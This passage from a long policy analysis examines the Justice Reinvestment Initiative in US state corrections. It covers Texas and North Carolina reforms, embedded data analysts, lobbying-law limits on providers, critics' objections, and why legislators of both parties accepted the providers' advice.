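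The plan still authorised bonds for three new prisons, with 3,990 beds in total, but Texas could build them only if the new programmes fell short and the Budget Board agreed that they were necessary. Legislators who doubted that treatment would work could therefore vote for the plan without relying on treatment alone.

The budget table in the brief compares what the prison department requested for 2008 and 2009 with what the legislature approved. Amounts are in millions of dollars, after the governor's vetoes. The first four rows show spending above the existing level.

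| | Requested | Approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment and alternatives to prison | 95 | 241 |
| Temporary beds | 184 | 37 |
| Debt payments on new prisons | 56 | 5 |
| Other operating costs | 187 | 174 |
| Total of the four rows above | 523 | 457 |
| Bonds for new prisons | 378 | 233, if needed |

The table shows that the $523 million given as the averted cost in the Urban Institute's 2016 assessment was the department's entire request for extra operating money, including $95 million for treatment and similar programmes. The brief puts averted costs at $444 million if Texas never built the three prisons and $211 million if it did. The widely cited $241 million "reinvestment" was only about $146 million more than the department had already requested for such programmes.

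More importantly, prison spending did not fall. The legislature approved $457 million more than the existing level. The savings are the difference between that increase and the larger one the department had asked for, and legislatures don't usually give agencies everything they request. Texas avoided a large construction bill, but it had no unspent money to move from prisons to treatment.

#### What the population did

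The CSG Justice Center's *Justice Reinvestment in Texas* (2009) reports that the prison population grew by only 529 between January 2007 and December 2008, far below the 5,141 the Budget Board had expected. In January 2009 the Board forecast no bed shortage until August 2013, and then a shortage of only 1,293 beds.

The reform's new facilities can't explain all of this, because many had not opened. By January 2009 only 309 of the 1,400 beds for people who broke supervision rules were in use. A shortage of certified counsellors deterred contractors, while residents and local officials opposed centres in Amarillo, El Paso and Austin.

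Probation did not improve much either. The 2009 report's summary says that probation revocations to prison fell by 4 percent between 2006 and 2008, but the report's table shows that they rose from 23,214 to 24,028. The revocation rate fell slightly, from 14.7 to 14.2 percent, because more people were on probation.

Most of the change came from parole. Average monthly parole releases rose from 1,504 in 2006 to 1,719 in 2008, or nearly 2,600 more a year. Returns to prison from parole fell from 9,875 to 7,444. Together these changes roughly equal the gap between the forecast and actual populations at the end of 2008.

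The reform probably helped with both. Many prisoners had to finish a treatment programme before release, so more places meant shorter delays, and parole officers were making more use of short stays in secure centres. But part of the change came before the new budget began in September 2007. The Budget Board's forecast assumed that the parole board would keep approving 26 percent of cases, but the approval rate was almost 30 percent in the year that ended that August. By December, four months into the budget, the prison population was already about 2,200 below the forecast.

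So the Texas baseline was somewhat too high, at least in its assumption about parole. Perhaps the parole board approved more people because the Sunset Commission and the legislature were watching it, in which case the diagnosis itself helped raise approvals before any law passed. We can't tell from the data whether approvals would have risen anyway.

The prison population stayed roughly level after that. Austin and colleagues, using a count that runs about 16,000 higher, give 171,790 in 2007, 173,648 in 2010 and 172,224 in 2011. They present this as a mixed result, since Texas had about as many prisoners as when it started. But the original forecast had implied an increase of more than 10,000 between 2007 and 2011, and the actual increase was about 400.

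RealClearPolicy's *What If Texas Had Never Reformed Its Criminal Justice System?* (2016) defends the reform but grants that no one can know how fast the prison population would have grown without it. It cites rising imprisonment in New Mexico, Oklahoma and Arkansas, which it describes as states without major justice reinvestment. Comparing states is the right kind of evidence, but this comparison is weak because Austin and colleagues list both Oklahoma and Arkansas among the states that had passed justice reinvestment laws by 2013.

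The Texas case supports a modest version of the providers' claim. The analysts identified real problems, the legislature acted on them, and a shortage that would have justified several new prisons did not appear. It is unclear how much of this the law caused.

### Analysts in residence

Once the analysts leave, a state may be unable to repeat their work. Austin and colleagues complained that short, intensive projects did not teach states to monitor their own reforms. In March 2023 the CSG Justice Center and the Bureau of Justice Assistance announced a program to place data analysts in state corrections departments at no charge, which partly addressed this problem.

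The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Initiative Launched to Help State Corrections Agencies Expand Data Analysis Capacity* offered up to six departments places lasting three months to a year. Twenty-seven agencies applied, and the Center chose four: California, Louisiana, West Virginia and Wyoming. Center staff and Arizona State University faculty mentored the analysts.

The embedded analysts' work was more routine than a study of what drives prison growth. According to the CSG Justice Center's *How Embedded Data Analysts Are Transforming State Corrections Systems* (2025), Louisiana's analyst helped test the new system that determines release dates and built five dashboards that display current figures. Wyoming's analyst also built five, on subjects including recidivism and health care, and a prison administrator there used them to track assaults. California's analyst wrote 20 procedures for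 collecting and cleaning data on mental health and the justice system.

West Virginia had merged its prisons, jails and juvenile centres in 2018, but its reports did not yet reflect the change. The department's chief of staff said that executives used to phone the research office or search old emails for figures, and that the new dashboards helped them answer legislators' questions about hiring and keeping staff. These accounts come from the Center and from officials who received free help, so they are good evidence of what the analysts built but weaker evidence of how much it improved decisions.

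The scheme expanded in December 2024, when the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Apply for the New Smart Supervision Resident Analyst Program* (2024) offered two probation or parole agencies a full-time analyst each for a year. In 2025 the Center made the prison placements part of a wider programme called Advancing Data in Corrections.

The CSG Justice Center (2025) announced in May that the federal government had ended much of its support on April 22, but the resident analyst program continued. In June, the CSG Justice Center's *Apply Now for Resident Analyst Program to Increase Data Analysis Capacity* (2025) invited departments to apply for new placements lasting six to twelve months, still with funding from the Bureau. Applicants had to explain how they would maintain the analyst's work afterwards and submit letters of support from the heads of the agency, its computing staff and its research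 office.

A resident analyst works for the department rather than for a working group. The department chooses the project and controls the results, and no legislator or judge has to sign the application. This arrangement may produce better records for a future working group, but it doesn't give the minority party its own analyst. An analyst inside the department is also unlikely to reassure legislators who suspect it of hiding a problem.

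## How findings become a bill, and what is left out

Texas put most of its 2007 plan into the state budget and never had a formal working group. North Carolina went through the whole process, from a signed request to a separate statute, the Justice Reinvestment Act of 2011. The CSG Justice Center and Pew cited the Act as an example of how much their method could achieve, and critics of the method objected to much of its contents.

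### From findings to law in North Carolina

Pew Charitable Trusts' *Public Safety in North Carolina* (2013) lists six leaders who asked for help in 2009: Governor Beverly Perdue, the chief justice, the leaders of both legislative chambers and the two minority leaders. Democrats then held the governorship and both chambers. Republicans won both chambers in November 2010, so the two minority leaders who had signed, Phil Berger and Paul Stam, were leading the new majorities when the bill arrived. If only Democrats had made the request, Republicans could easily have dropped the project.

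Pew describes North Carolina's problem as a shortage of about 8,500 prison beds by 2019, which would cost the state another $2 billion over the decade. The CSG Justice Center's *Justice Reinvestment in North Carolina* (2011) instead gives expected growth of about 3,900 prisoners, or 10 percent, by 2020. The shortage figure is larger and makes a stronger case for a new law. The two figures measure different things, as they did in Texas, and may also come from different forecasts.

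The Center's staff worked with the state for 18 months. They found that more than half of prison admissions followed a failure on probation, and that only about 15 percent of people leaving prison were supervised afterwards. North Carolina had abolished parole in 1994. They also found that treatment programmes outside prison weren't aimed at the people who would benefit most. According to Correction News (2011), the state corrections department's newsletter, the staff showed their findings to district attorneys and defence lawyers as well as to the leadership group.

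The Act addressed each finding. Probation officers could now punish a broken rule quickly, for example with two or three days in jail, without first going back to a judge. For more serious violations, a judge could order 90 days of confinement, but could send someone to prison for the full sentence only if they had committed a new crime, absconded, or already served two periods of confinement. Everyone leaving prison after a felony would be supervised, and the department had to concentrate its officers on the people most likely to reoffend. The Act also gave prisoners an incentive to take part in treatment and expanded a program that diverts some people with drug charges from the usual punishment.

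The Act raised the penalties for people who repeatedly commit breaking and entering, and the new supervision rule meant that thousands of people who would once have left prison free of conditions could now go back for breaking them. Austin and colleagues estimated that the longer sentences and supervision would add nearly 2,000 prisoners. They also point out that the plan moved about 1,200 people convicted of misdemeanours, which are less serious crimes, from state prisons to county jails. This freed state prison beds but did not reduce the number of people locked up.

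Only a small share of the savings went to treatment. The Justice Center expected the Act to save or avert $560 million by 2017. It said the state could spend over $4 million more a year on treatment, an increase of 40 percent. For the first two years, its chart shows $79 million of savings and $8 million of reinvestment, or about a tenth. Correction News reports the $4 million as the total for the two-year budget, which would make the share about a twentieth.

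Prosecutors and conservative legislators could support this package because it promised more supervision and tougher treatment of burglars, and reformers could support it because fewer people would go to prison for missed appointments. The working group had settled these terms before anyone introduced a bill, and the legislature then adopted every option that needed a new law, with few public concessions.

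### Ten weeks in the legislature

Republicans David Guice and John Faircloth and Democrats Alice Bordsen and Earline Parmon sponsored the bill, which the House received in early April 2011. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Justice Reinvestment Act* (2011), a late version of the bill, shows that a House committee replaced the text on April 14 and again on May 31, the full House passed its version in early June, and a Senate committee replaced the text again on June 9.

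The Senate passed the bill unanimously. The House accepted the Senate's changes on June 15 by 115 votes to 1, according to LegiScan's *Justice Reinvestment Act*, and Perdue signed the bill eight days later. A second law, House Bill 335, then made changes and technical corrections, according to the corrections department's page on the *Justice Reinvestment Act*.

Legislators had only ten weeks to study a long rewrite of the criminal law, which suggests that many of them relied on the working group's agreement. One legislator who had worked on the bill told constituents in the Tryon Daily Bulletin's *Justice Reinvestment Act* (2011) that the bill was based on a year of research by the Justice Center.

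### Who writes the text

The Justice Center says that North Carolina's legislators "translated" the policy options into the bill. Austin and colleagues, who had little reason to protect the providers, also say that the provider usually recommends and the state drafts. The bill's history fits this account. According to the UNC School of Government's *Justice Reinvestment Act*, for example, the Senate committee's June version added a clause that classed the state's sentencing commission as part of the administration of criminal justice, which an outside analyst is unlikely to have thought of.

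In other states, providers did more of the writing. GiveWell (2014), a charity evaluator, investigated Pew's criminal justice project before the foundation Good Ventures gave the project $3 million. Jay Neal, a Georgia legislator who co-sponsored that state's reform, told GiveWell that Pew helped design and draft the bill. In Arkansas, Pew wrote an outline of the bill after the working group chose its reforms, according to Grant Tennille, then the governor's deputy chief of staff.

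GiveWell found both men through Pew, which also reviewed the page before publication, so their praise for Pew should be discounted somewhat. Their account of Pew's role in drafting is fairly credible, because a foundation that presents itself as a neutral helper gains little when people learn that it helped write a state's criminal law.

Neal gave one piece of evidence about why a state might want such help. When Georgia later tried, without Pew, to reform its services for people leaving prison, the state's reform council struggled to design a proposal and hired a consultant whom Pew had recommended. Legislatures have their own lawyers who can put a policy into statutory language, but are less likely to have someone who knows how a similar clause worked in South Carolina.

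The Council of State Governments, the Justice Center's parent, reprinted North Carolina's Act as suggested legislation for other states. The reprint, *Justice Reinvestment Statement*, cites the legislature's Research Division for the fact that the Act was based on the Center's recommendations. The Council thus offered the Center's recommendations to other states with the authority of a law that had passed almost unanimously.

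Even where state employees write every word of a bill, the provider may influence the text by estimating its effects. While legislators in the two states GiveWell examined were still negotiating, Pew calculated how proposals and amendments would change the prison population. A senator who wants to drop a clause then has to explain why the state should pay for, say, 400 more prison beds. Legislators in most states have few other sources for such estimates at short notice. In Nebraska, the governor responded only by doubting the projection.

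### Where technical help becomes lobbying

Most providers are charities, and US tax law limits their lobbying. Under section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code, lobbying can't be a "substantial part" of what a charity does. Because that phrase is vague, most charities can choose a fixed spending limit instead. The limit is 20 percent of the first $500,000 a charity spends on its work each year, plus smaller percentages of any spending above that, up to a maximum of $1 million. Under this option, an organisation as large as Pew could spend $1 million a year on lobbying for all its causes in every state. Private foundations, which usually depend on one donor or family, get no allowance and must pay a tax on any lobbying spending.

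The legal definition of lobbying is narrower than the everyday one. Direct lobbying means referring to specific legislation and taking a position on it when communicating with a legislator, a legislator's staff or another official who helps to make laws. Most of an analyst's work before policy proposals exist is therefore not lobbying. Neither is advice to a corrections department about its own rules, because the definition covers acts of legislatures, not regulations.

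Two exceptions matter once there is a bill or a specific proposal. One is for "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research". Despite the word "nonpartisan", Treasury regulations allow the analysis to support or oppose a bill. It must set out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion, and the charity can't send it only to people on one side. The analysis can't directly urge readers to act, for example by telling them to phone their senator.

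The other exception is for technical advice that a governmental body or committee requests in writing. The advice doesn't have to pass the full-and-fair test, and it can include opinions if the body asked for them or if they relate directly to what it asked. The request must be made in the name of the body or committee, not by an individual member, and the answer must be available to every member. Minority members of a committee are therefore entitled to see the same advice as the chair, which is close to what a working group is supposed to provide.

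This is one reason a JRI project begins with a formal letter, although it isn't obvious that the signatures of leaders from three branches amount to a request from a single governmental body. A written request from a working group created by statute, as Kansas's was, would be safer for the provider.

Federal grant money comes with stricter rules. A criminal-code provision, 18 U.S.C. 1913, bars the use of congressionally appropriated money to influence legislation unless Congress has expressly authorised it, and since 2002 the ban has covered state and local legislation too. Congress created JRI to support "criminal justice reform" by the states, but that does not clearly authorise lobbying for it. Under separate federal rules on grant costs, grants cannot pay for attempts to influence state bills, but they can pay for a factual or technical presentation to a legislature on the subject of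 the grant if the legislature or its staff has made a documented request.

The table applies these rules to four things that a provider's analyst might do.

| What the analyst does | Tax rules for charities | Federal grant money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tells a working group why the prison population is growing | Not lobbying | Allowed |
| Answers a committee's written request for an opinion on a bill | Exempt, if every member can have the answer | Facts and estimates allowed, but not urging members to pass it |
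| Sends all legislators an unrequested, full and fair study that supports a bill | Exempt | Probably not allowed |
| Phones a senator to ask for a yes vote | Lobbying, which counts towards the charity's limit | Not allowed |

The source of funding therefore partly determines what a provider can do. North Carolina's project had a federal grant as well as Pew's support, while Pew funded its own projects. In Arkansas, according to Tennille, Pew hired the firm Cranford Johnson Robinson Woods to do government and public relations for the reform, and Tennille's wife led the firm's work. Pew also brought in experts to build support for bills, arranged meetings between supporters and police groups, and courted the local press.

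A federal grantee could not have charged most of that to its grant. But JRI was a partnership, so the federal government could pay for analysis in a state while Pew paid for persuasion there or nationally. Pew also gave money to conservative groups that spoke up for reform. This was presumably legal and probably helped bills pass. However, the term "technical assistance" described only part of what the partners did, and a legislator who later found out about the public relations firm might reasonably have wondered what else they had done.

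The Crime and Justice Institute gave neutral testimony in Nebraska but still lost the governor's trust. Following the lobbying rules protects a provider's tax status and its grant, but opponents of a bill judge the provider by which side its numbers support.

### The offences that reformers avoided

Consensus also determined which prisoners a reform would affect. Most working groups left sentences for violent crimes largely unchanged, although people serving them make up over half of state prisoners.

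Suppose a state has 20,000 prisoners, 10,800 of them imprisoned for violent crimes. To cut the total by a quarter without releasing any of the violent offenders earlier, it would need 5,000 fewer prisoners among the other 9,200, a cut of more than half. Many of those 9,200 have long criminal records, and others are already serving short sentences, so the state would soon run out of people whom a cautious legislator would agree to keep out of prison.

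Shorter stays for everyone would reduce prison populations much more. Austin and colleagues note that the average prison stay had risen to 29 months and calculate that returning to the earlier average of 21 months would cut the number of state prisoners by more than 400,000. But a state can't shorten the average that much if it exempts the people who serve the longest.

Two unsuccessful bills, S. 2772 in the Senate and H.R. 4080 in the House, would have written this preference into law. They would have set up a JRI grant programme whose first priority was public safety, through policies ensuring that "violent offenders are incarcerated". Sabol and Baumann report that the Council of State Governments, Pew and the Urban Institute supported the bills and testified for them. They conclude that the bills would have prevented the federal programme from dealing with violent offenders at all.

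That may go too far. The words they quote require prison for violent offenders but do not set the length of their sentences, so a state could have imprisoned everyone convicted of robbery and still cut the term from twelve years to nine. The press release they cite for the Council's support is also weak evidence, because it is about a different bill, on mental health. The testimony is better evidence, and it fits the programme's guidance on saving prison space for violent offenders. A provider that wanted to shorten violent offenders' sentences would have had to argue against its own funder.

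Harvell and colleagues found that some states did reduce the penalties for lower-level violent crimes, usually by moving the least serious cases into a lesser category. Of the 28 states in JRI by 2016, Sabol and Baumann count 18 that changed sentencing in some way and 20 that changed how people leave prison, for example by widening eligibility for parole. But they also cite the National Research Council, a scientific adviser to the US government, which judged the sentencing reforms of the 2000s "relatively minor" and aimed at less serious offences. The legal scholar Michael O'Hear found that states tended to offset lighter sentences for some crimes with heavier ones for others, as North Carolina did with breaking and entering.

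Working groups had an obvious reason to avoid sentences for serious crimes, since a sheriff and a public defender are unlikely to agree on the right sentence for armed robbery. Austin and colleagues add that any proposals to shorten these sentences were often the first dropped in negotiations, because the providers gave such priority to passing a law. Harvell and colleagues agree that opposition narrowed some packages and helped defeat the legislation in a handful of states.

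### The 2013 dissent

*Ending Mass Incarceration*, published in April 2013 by ten researchers and advocates, is the most serious criticism of JRI from people who shared its original aims. The ten included Susan Tucker and Eric Cadora, who had written the 2003 proposal; James Austin, who had worked on the first state projects; Todd Clear, whose research the neighbourhood argument drew on; and Vanita Gupta of the American Civil Liberties Union, who later led the Justice Department's civil rights division.

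They credited JRI with bringing conservative politicians into the debate and getting state officials to consider lowering prison populations at all. Their main complaint was that the providers answered mainly to those officials, and not to the people who lived in the neighbourhoods that prisoners came from. This resulted from the same special access to officials that made the method effective.

#### Communities outside the room

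Providers often held town hall meetings. Austin and colleagues argued that people who attend a town hall aren't partners in the decision, and that local groups that had worked on prison reform for years were often left out or joined too late.

Oklahoma was their example of what went wrong. The state's working group, which started in 2011, gave the police a new grant programme and gave prosecutors a veto over prisoners' requests to change their sentences. It made these concessions before any local advocacy group had a say. A weak law followed in 2012. The state's 2014 budget didn't mention it, and some of its original supporters were already calling for repeal.

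They acknowledged that Ohio was different. Reform groups there had a close relationship with state corrections officials, who insisted on including them. This is encouraging, but it depended on relationships that existed before the provider arrived, and a provider can't create those in six months.

West Virginia was the most damaging case. In 2012 a coalition of advocacy groups backed S.B. 342, which would have reduced some drug manufacturing and distribution crimes to misdemeanours, replaced arrest with a written citation for most misdemeanours, and released more people before trial. The Senate passed it unanimously, but it lost support on the House floor and its backers withdrew it. They expected to pass it in 2013, partly because the state was defying court orders to relieve its crowded jails.

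JRI then came to the state and, according to Austin and colleagues, led legislators to abandon the earlier bill. The new recommendations dropped all of the bill's changes to drug crimes, arrests and pretrial release, and concentrated on supervision and drug treatment after prison. Under them, the state was projected to have 7,418 prisoners in 2018, compared with 7,531 in 2012.

If that account is right, the technical help left West Virginia with a weaker reform than it would otherwise have had. But the account comes from people who preferred the first bill, which had already failed once in the House, and nobody can know whether it would have passed the second time.

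#### Savings for the agencies

The authors called the lack of investment in neighbourhoods probably the most glaring weakness of JRI. Pennsylvania's 2012 law instead set aside $1 million for victims' services, including a victim notification system, and $400,000 to develop tools to help judges estimate the risk of reoffending. The rest was for local police, county probation departments, the corrections department and the parole board, although crime in the state had fallen by 14 percent.

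Sabol and Baumann later found the same pattern across the country. No JRI state put money into reviving neighbourhoods with high imprisonment rates or into crime prevention outside the justice system.

Spending more on supervision can also send more people to prison if that is the usual response to violations, because an officer with fewer people to watch will catch more missed appointments and failed drug tests. Austin and colleagues noted a related problem with drug treatment, which is that relapse is common and someone who relapses during treatment required by probation may go to prison. They also pointed out that JRI did not analyse how its proposals would affect racial disparities, even though the original plan was meant to repair harm that had fallen mostly on black and Latino neighbourhoods.

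They wanted local coalitions to demand reform instead. Their main example was New York, where activists campaigned for years against the state's harsh drug laws. Felony drug arrests in New York City fell from 45,978 in 1998 to 21,149 in 2011, and the number of people the city's judges sent to prison for drug felonies fell from 8,614 to 2,224. Those declines were much larger than most JRI states could show. But the early declines came mostly from changes in policing, and their account doesn't establish that the campaigns caused those changes. The legislature didn't substantially reform the drug laws until 2009.

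### The providers' reply

The providers defended their approach in interviews and in their own publications. In a report published the same month as the dissent, the CSG Justice Center (2013) described a method in which experts use a state's own data to develop "practical, consensus-based policies". Consensus was the purpose, so the Center did not see the narrow results as a fault.

They said they lacked the skills to invest in neighbourhoods and, as Sabol and Baumann report, that there was no agreement on how best to do so. They also pointed out that the state agencies had serious problems of their own. If 85 percent of the people leaving North Carolina's prisons get no supervision or help, someone ought to deal with that.

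A provider that lacks a skill can bring in someone who has it, as the Justice Center did in Kansas. It worked with Urban Strategies, a St. Louis nonprofit, to help form a group of city officials, bankers, foundations, and university and hospital staff, who met for about a year to plan the revival of part of Wichita. The group chose housing as its priority, and the city hired a developer to draw up a plan. Austin and colleagues concede that no residents or local advocates took part and that the project stalled. Still, it suggests that providers lacked expertise partly because of what their funders were willing to pay for.

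The stronger defence is that a narrow law is better than no law. Sabol and Baumann acknowledge that the parties could not easily have compromised within JRI on reducing sentences for violent crime. A first law can also lead to a second. Harvell and colleagues report that several states returned to JRI to pursue changes their legislatures had rejected the first time, or because the politics had improved. Austin and some of his colleagues had once counted on this themselves in the first states.

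Whether a narrow law is better depends on what would have happened without it, and the evidence differs from state to state. Tennille told GiveWell that in Arkansas the main supporters of reform before Pew arrived were the legislature's Black Caucus and its Democratic allies, who had no concrete proposal and were unlikely to pass anything stronger than the eventual law. Neal thought that Georgia would probably have passed some reform without Pew, but that it would have relied less on data and might have been weaker. In those two states the narrow deal seems to have been the best one available, at least to officials who helped make it.

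Adam Gelb, who directed Pew's project, told GiveWell that Colorado was the only state to have passed a similar series of reforms without going through JRI. This suggests that comprehensive laws were rare without outside help. But Sabol and Baumann found that between 2000 and 2016 every state passed at least one reform of the kind JRI promoted. They think JRI may have sped up legislation, but they can't show that it caused the reforms.

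West Virginia, unlike Arkansas, already had a broader bill with wide support. In such a state, a provider that requires everyone to agree gives the bill's opponents a second chance to weaken it, even if the provider's staff are completely neutral. Austin and colleagues advise involving local reformers from the start, which would at least have made it harder to discard the reformers' bill without an argument. It would also have made consensus harder to reach, and the providers had good reason to avoid that because they had a few months and a legislative deadline.

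## Why legislators of both parties accepted the advice

Leaving out violent crime made it easier for working groups to agree, but it doesn't explain why legislators from both parties believed figures from analysts paid by a large charity and the federal government.

People who ran or studied JRI have credited the analysts' way of working, goals that each party could call its own, the circumstances of the 2000s, and well-known conservatives who vouched for reform. All of these explanations could be partly true, but they lead to different advice for anyone who wants to copy the model. A foundation can take a way of working to another field, but it can't recreate the fall in crime that came before JRI.

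### The analysts' way of working

The providers say legislators accepted their advice because state leaders had invited them, the data belonged to the state, and the staff took neither party's side. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Public Safety Performance Project* (2012), a Q&A about the work, describes the help as nonpartisan and free of predetermined solutions.

The main evidence for this explanation comes from the Pew Charitable Trusts, whose evaluation staff hired outside experts to review the project and published a summary in 2021. The reviewers concluded that the working groups drove much of the success by building trust among officials, lawyers, victims' advocates and others, who then championed the reforms. They also concluded that using each state's own data in a nonpartisan process won over sceptics. The data gave members a reason for reform and some idea of what to change.

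Pew paid for the review and wrote the summary, with help from Jake Horowitz, who directed the project under review. The summary omits the reviewers' names, the number of people they interviewed, and how they chose those people. The easiest people to find would have been officials who had worked with Pew and passed a law, and they had good reason to remember the process as fair. Pew also reports no comparison with states that passed similar laws without its help. So the review is decent evidence that participants valued the working groups, but weak evidence that the groups changed anyone's vote.

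A further problem is that Pew was doing other things to win votes at the same time. Dagan and Teles (2015), in *How Conservatives Turned Against Mass Incarceration*, write that Pew "did not merely play the role of neutral technocrat". David Dagan, then a doctoral student in political science at Johns Hopkins University, and Steven Teles, a professor there, had interviewed many of the people involved. They report that Pew hired a conservative pollster to test messages before it settled on the language of reinvestment. It then presented reinvestment as a way to measure performance and hold agencies to account, which conservatives had long demanded of schools.

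Pew also paid for advocacy by conservatives, including Pat Nolan, a former Republican leader in the California Assembly who had served time in federal prison and then worked for Prison Fellowship, a Christian ministry to prisoners, and Marc Levin of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank. In states where the providers were giving technical assistance, Pew arranged and funded talks by Jerry Madden, the Republican who had led the reforms in the Texas House. Adam Gelb of Pew told Dagan and Teles that "conservatives hold the cards on this issue". He expected liberals to go along once conservatives were persuaded.

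A Republican senator in one of those states might have studied the analysts' charts at a working group and also heard Madden explain why Texas had stopped building prisons. If she then voted for the bill, nobody can say which persuaded her. Madden believed what he was saying, but because legislators could hear both, a state where Pew worked is not a clean test of whether neutral analysis wins trust.

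Dagan and Teles note that the funders did not try to take the credit. Pew neither hid nor advertised its support for conservative groups, and it let them make the argument in their own words. State politicians could therefore present the reform as their own. That probably helped, because a governor gains more from a law he can claim than from one a foundation claims for him. But keeping a low profile is in some tension with openness, since the less visible a funder is, the worse it looks when an opponent discovers its role.

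### Goals that each party could claim

Sabol and Baumann attribute JRI's appeal to its goals. Containing costs appealed to the right, and reducing prison populations to the left. The emphasis on programmes backed by good evidence appealed to people in either party who thought government programmes could work.

On this account, legislators didn't have to agree about why the prisons were full. Dagan and Teles found that liberals tended to blame structural racism and the poverty of most offenders, while conservatives blamed big government and stressed that prisoners could be redeemed. Dagan and Teles call this "transpartisan" agreement, in which two sides reach the same policy from different beliefs rather than by compromising. Some funders encouraged it. The openly liberal Public Welfare Foundation funded both Nolan's organisation and Levin's. Seema Gajwani, who led its criminal justice programme,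 said the conservative groups "use different words, which is what we want them to do".

The analysts' forecasts suited this kind of agreement. A projection of 1,500 fewer prisoners than expected is also a projection of savings on 1,500 beds, so a Democrat and a Republican could describe the same forecast differently to their constituents.

Cost does not seem to have been the main reason conservatives changed their position. Dagan and Teles point out in *The Conservative War on Prisons* (Washington Monthly, 2012) that in 2007, a year before the Great Recession, Texas declined to build the prisons its corrections department wanted even though it expected a large budget surplus. Their later book, *Prison Break*, concludes that the recession accounts for only a small part of the change among conservatives.

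Prisons are also a smaller part of state budgets than reformers implied. According to Sabol and Baumann, corrections never took more than 3.2 percent of total state spending between 1980 and 2015, and its share fell from 3 percent in 2000 to 2.4 percent in 2016. They calculate that if states had given all of that money to education, education's share of spending would still have fallen between 2000 and 2015. Rising spending on public welfare put far more pressure on school budgets than prisons did.

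Still, a legislator doesn't control all of that spending. Grover Norquist, the anti-tax campaigner, told Dagan and Teles that the money in prisons was "pennies" next to the big benefit programmes but "a huge lever" for a state legislator. Part of the disagreement over prisons' share of spending is about which total to use. The Urban Institute got a larger share by comparing corrections spending with states' general funds, the main pot of money that legislatures allocate. Sabol and Baumann object that some prison money comes from outside the general fund, so this method inflates the share. They are right about the arithmetic, but a budget chair who spends the session arguing over the general fund is likely to see prisons much as the Urban Institute did.

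Cost probably mattered to legislators more as a principle than as an emergency. In 2005 the Republican speaker of the Texas House put Madden in charge of the corrections committee and told him not to build new prisons because they cost too much. A Republican speaker in the 1990s with the same budget could have thought that prisons were worth the money. As Dagan and Teles say, whether prison costs too much depends on what one thinks it achieves, and by 2007 fewer conservatives were sure that more prisons meant less crime. The goals explanation therefore holds only if something had already weakened that belief.

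### The circumstances of the 2000s

Falling crime is an obvious possible explanation. Sabol and Baumann note that reformers could point to the lowest crime rates in 40 years alongside record prison populations and corrections spending. Dagan and Teles describe how the decline in crime changed the politics. Crime began to fall steeply in the early 1990s, and voters took several years to notice. By the early 2000s far fewer of them named it as the country's biggest problem, and after September 11, 2001, terrorism replaced it as the main security worry.

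Republicans also had less to gain from campaigning on crime. Democrats had passed their own severe crime bill in 1994, so it was harder to accuse them of being soft. In southern states such as Texas and Georgia, Republicans had won control of the whole state government. They no longer needed the issue to beat Democrats, and they alone had to answer for the cost of the prisons. Some legislators saw supporting reform as a way to distinguish themselves from other Republicans.

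Police and prosecutors opposed many of the reforms, but Dagan and Teles argue that these groups are not as central to the Republican Party as energy companies and the anti-abortion movement. In Washington Monthly, they contrast this with climate change. When environmentalists tried to win over evangelical Christians by talking about "creation care", the main conservative evangelical leaders shut the effort down because it threatened the party's ties with energy producers.

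For this reason Dagan and Teles doubt that other causes can repeat the success. They think the same approach could work for issues that advocates can frame as limiting government, such as surveillance or military spending, but probably not for issues that call for more regulation, taxes or spending. By that reasoning, it probably would not work for rules on AI developers, however good the analysis behind them.

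The providers also chose states that seemed receptive to reform. Pew wrote in 2012 that it worked with a few states each year that "demonstrate commitment" to the process. According to Open Philanthropy (2014), which funded Pew's project, the Bureau of Justice Assistance and Pew consulted closely but assessed each state separately, so a state had to look promising to both. Sabol and Baumann add that states had to show evidence of earlier reform to join JRI, which helps explain why most participating states had already passed similar laws.

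Some states had already passed sentencing reforms before they joined JRI, which weakens the claim that the method created trust. A legislature that has voted to send fewer people to prison for drug possession has shown that its members can politically survive such a vote. Analysts who then propose similar changes are advising people who have partly made up their minds. Sabol and Baumann allow that states may have passed reforms in order to qualify, in which case JRI had an effect before it started, but they give no evidence on how often that happened.

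### Two decisions in Texas

Falling crime and Republican control can't fully explain why legislators accepted the advice, because in Texas the same people decided differently two years apart. In 2005 Madden and the Democratic senator John Whitmire got the legislature to pass a plan for shorter probation terms, arguing that officers with smaller caseloads would supervise people better. Governor Rick Perry vetoed the plan, citing objections from prosecutors. In 2007 Madden and Whitmire brought back a revised version with far more money for treatment, and Perry accepted it.

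Both times, Republicans ran the state and crime was no longer the public's main worry. The preparation for the bill had changed. The CSG Justice Center had analysed the state's records at the request of its leaders, and the Legislative Budget Board had forecast the shortage of beds. Madden had asked activists from the left and the right to rework the probation plan together. He and Whitmire had also met Perry shortly before the session, which they believe helped persuade him.

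The providers would credit the analysis and the forecast. The rewriting and the meeting were ordinary politics, which Texas would probably have needed anyway. Texas law also added pressure, because corrections officials must get approval from the attorney general and the governor to hold more people when the prisons approach capacity. Perry could not ignore the forecast and let the prisons fill up, as a governor elsewhere might have done.

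The analysis arrived between a veto and a signature, which is consistent with the data having mattered and fits the providers' case better than anything in Pew's review. But this is one state, and at least four things changed at once.

### What trusted conservatives imply about data

Dagan and Teles give most weight to identity. They borrow the term "identity vouching" from Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, for what happens when someone with unquestioned standing in a political camp assures the others that they can accept an idea and still belong. Until then, they write in Washington Monthly, studies and randomised trials are useless for persuading committed partisans. Nolan, for example, gathered the signatures of Newt Gingrich and the former attorney general Ed Meese for Right on Crime, a campaign that the Texas Public Policy Foundation launched in 2010 to make reform respectable among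 conservatives. If they are right, a provider's charts persuade such partisans only after somebody else has vouched for the idea. "Useless" looks too strong, because Texas, Kansas and Arizona had all passed their laws before Right on Crime began, and the Texas debate relied heavily on the state's own forecasts and statistics. However, Madden was a reliable conservative who could vouch for the Texas plan, and Ricketts phoned other Republican governors before he let the analysts into Nebraska. The evidence for vouching comes largely from interviews with the people who did it, and they may overrate its effect. It seems fair to conclude that data can settle what to do about prisons for legislators who are already willing to act, but often can't persuade the rest to act.

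### Help for the willing

Research on lobbying suggests the same explanation. Political scientists noticed in the 1960s that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which is odd if the purpose of lobbying is to change minds or buy votes. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, also point out that contributions are too small to buy votes. One careful study of farm groups found that their contributions affected votes on two farm bills, but the extra money came to only $180 per vote on one bill and $130 on the other.

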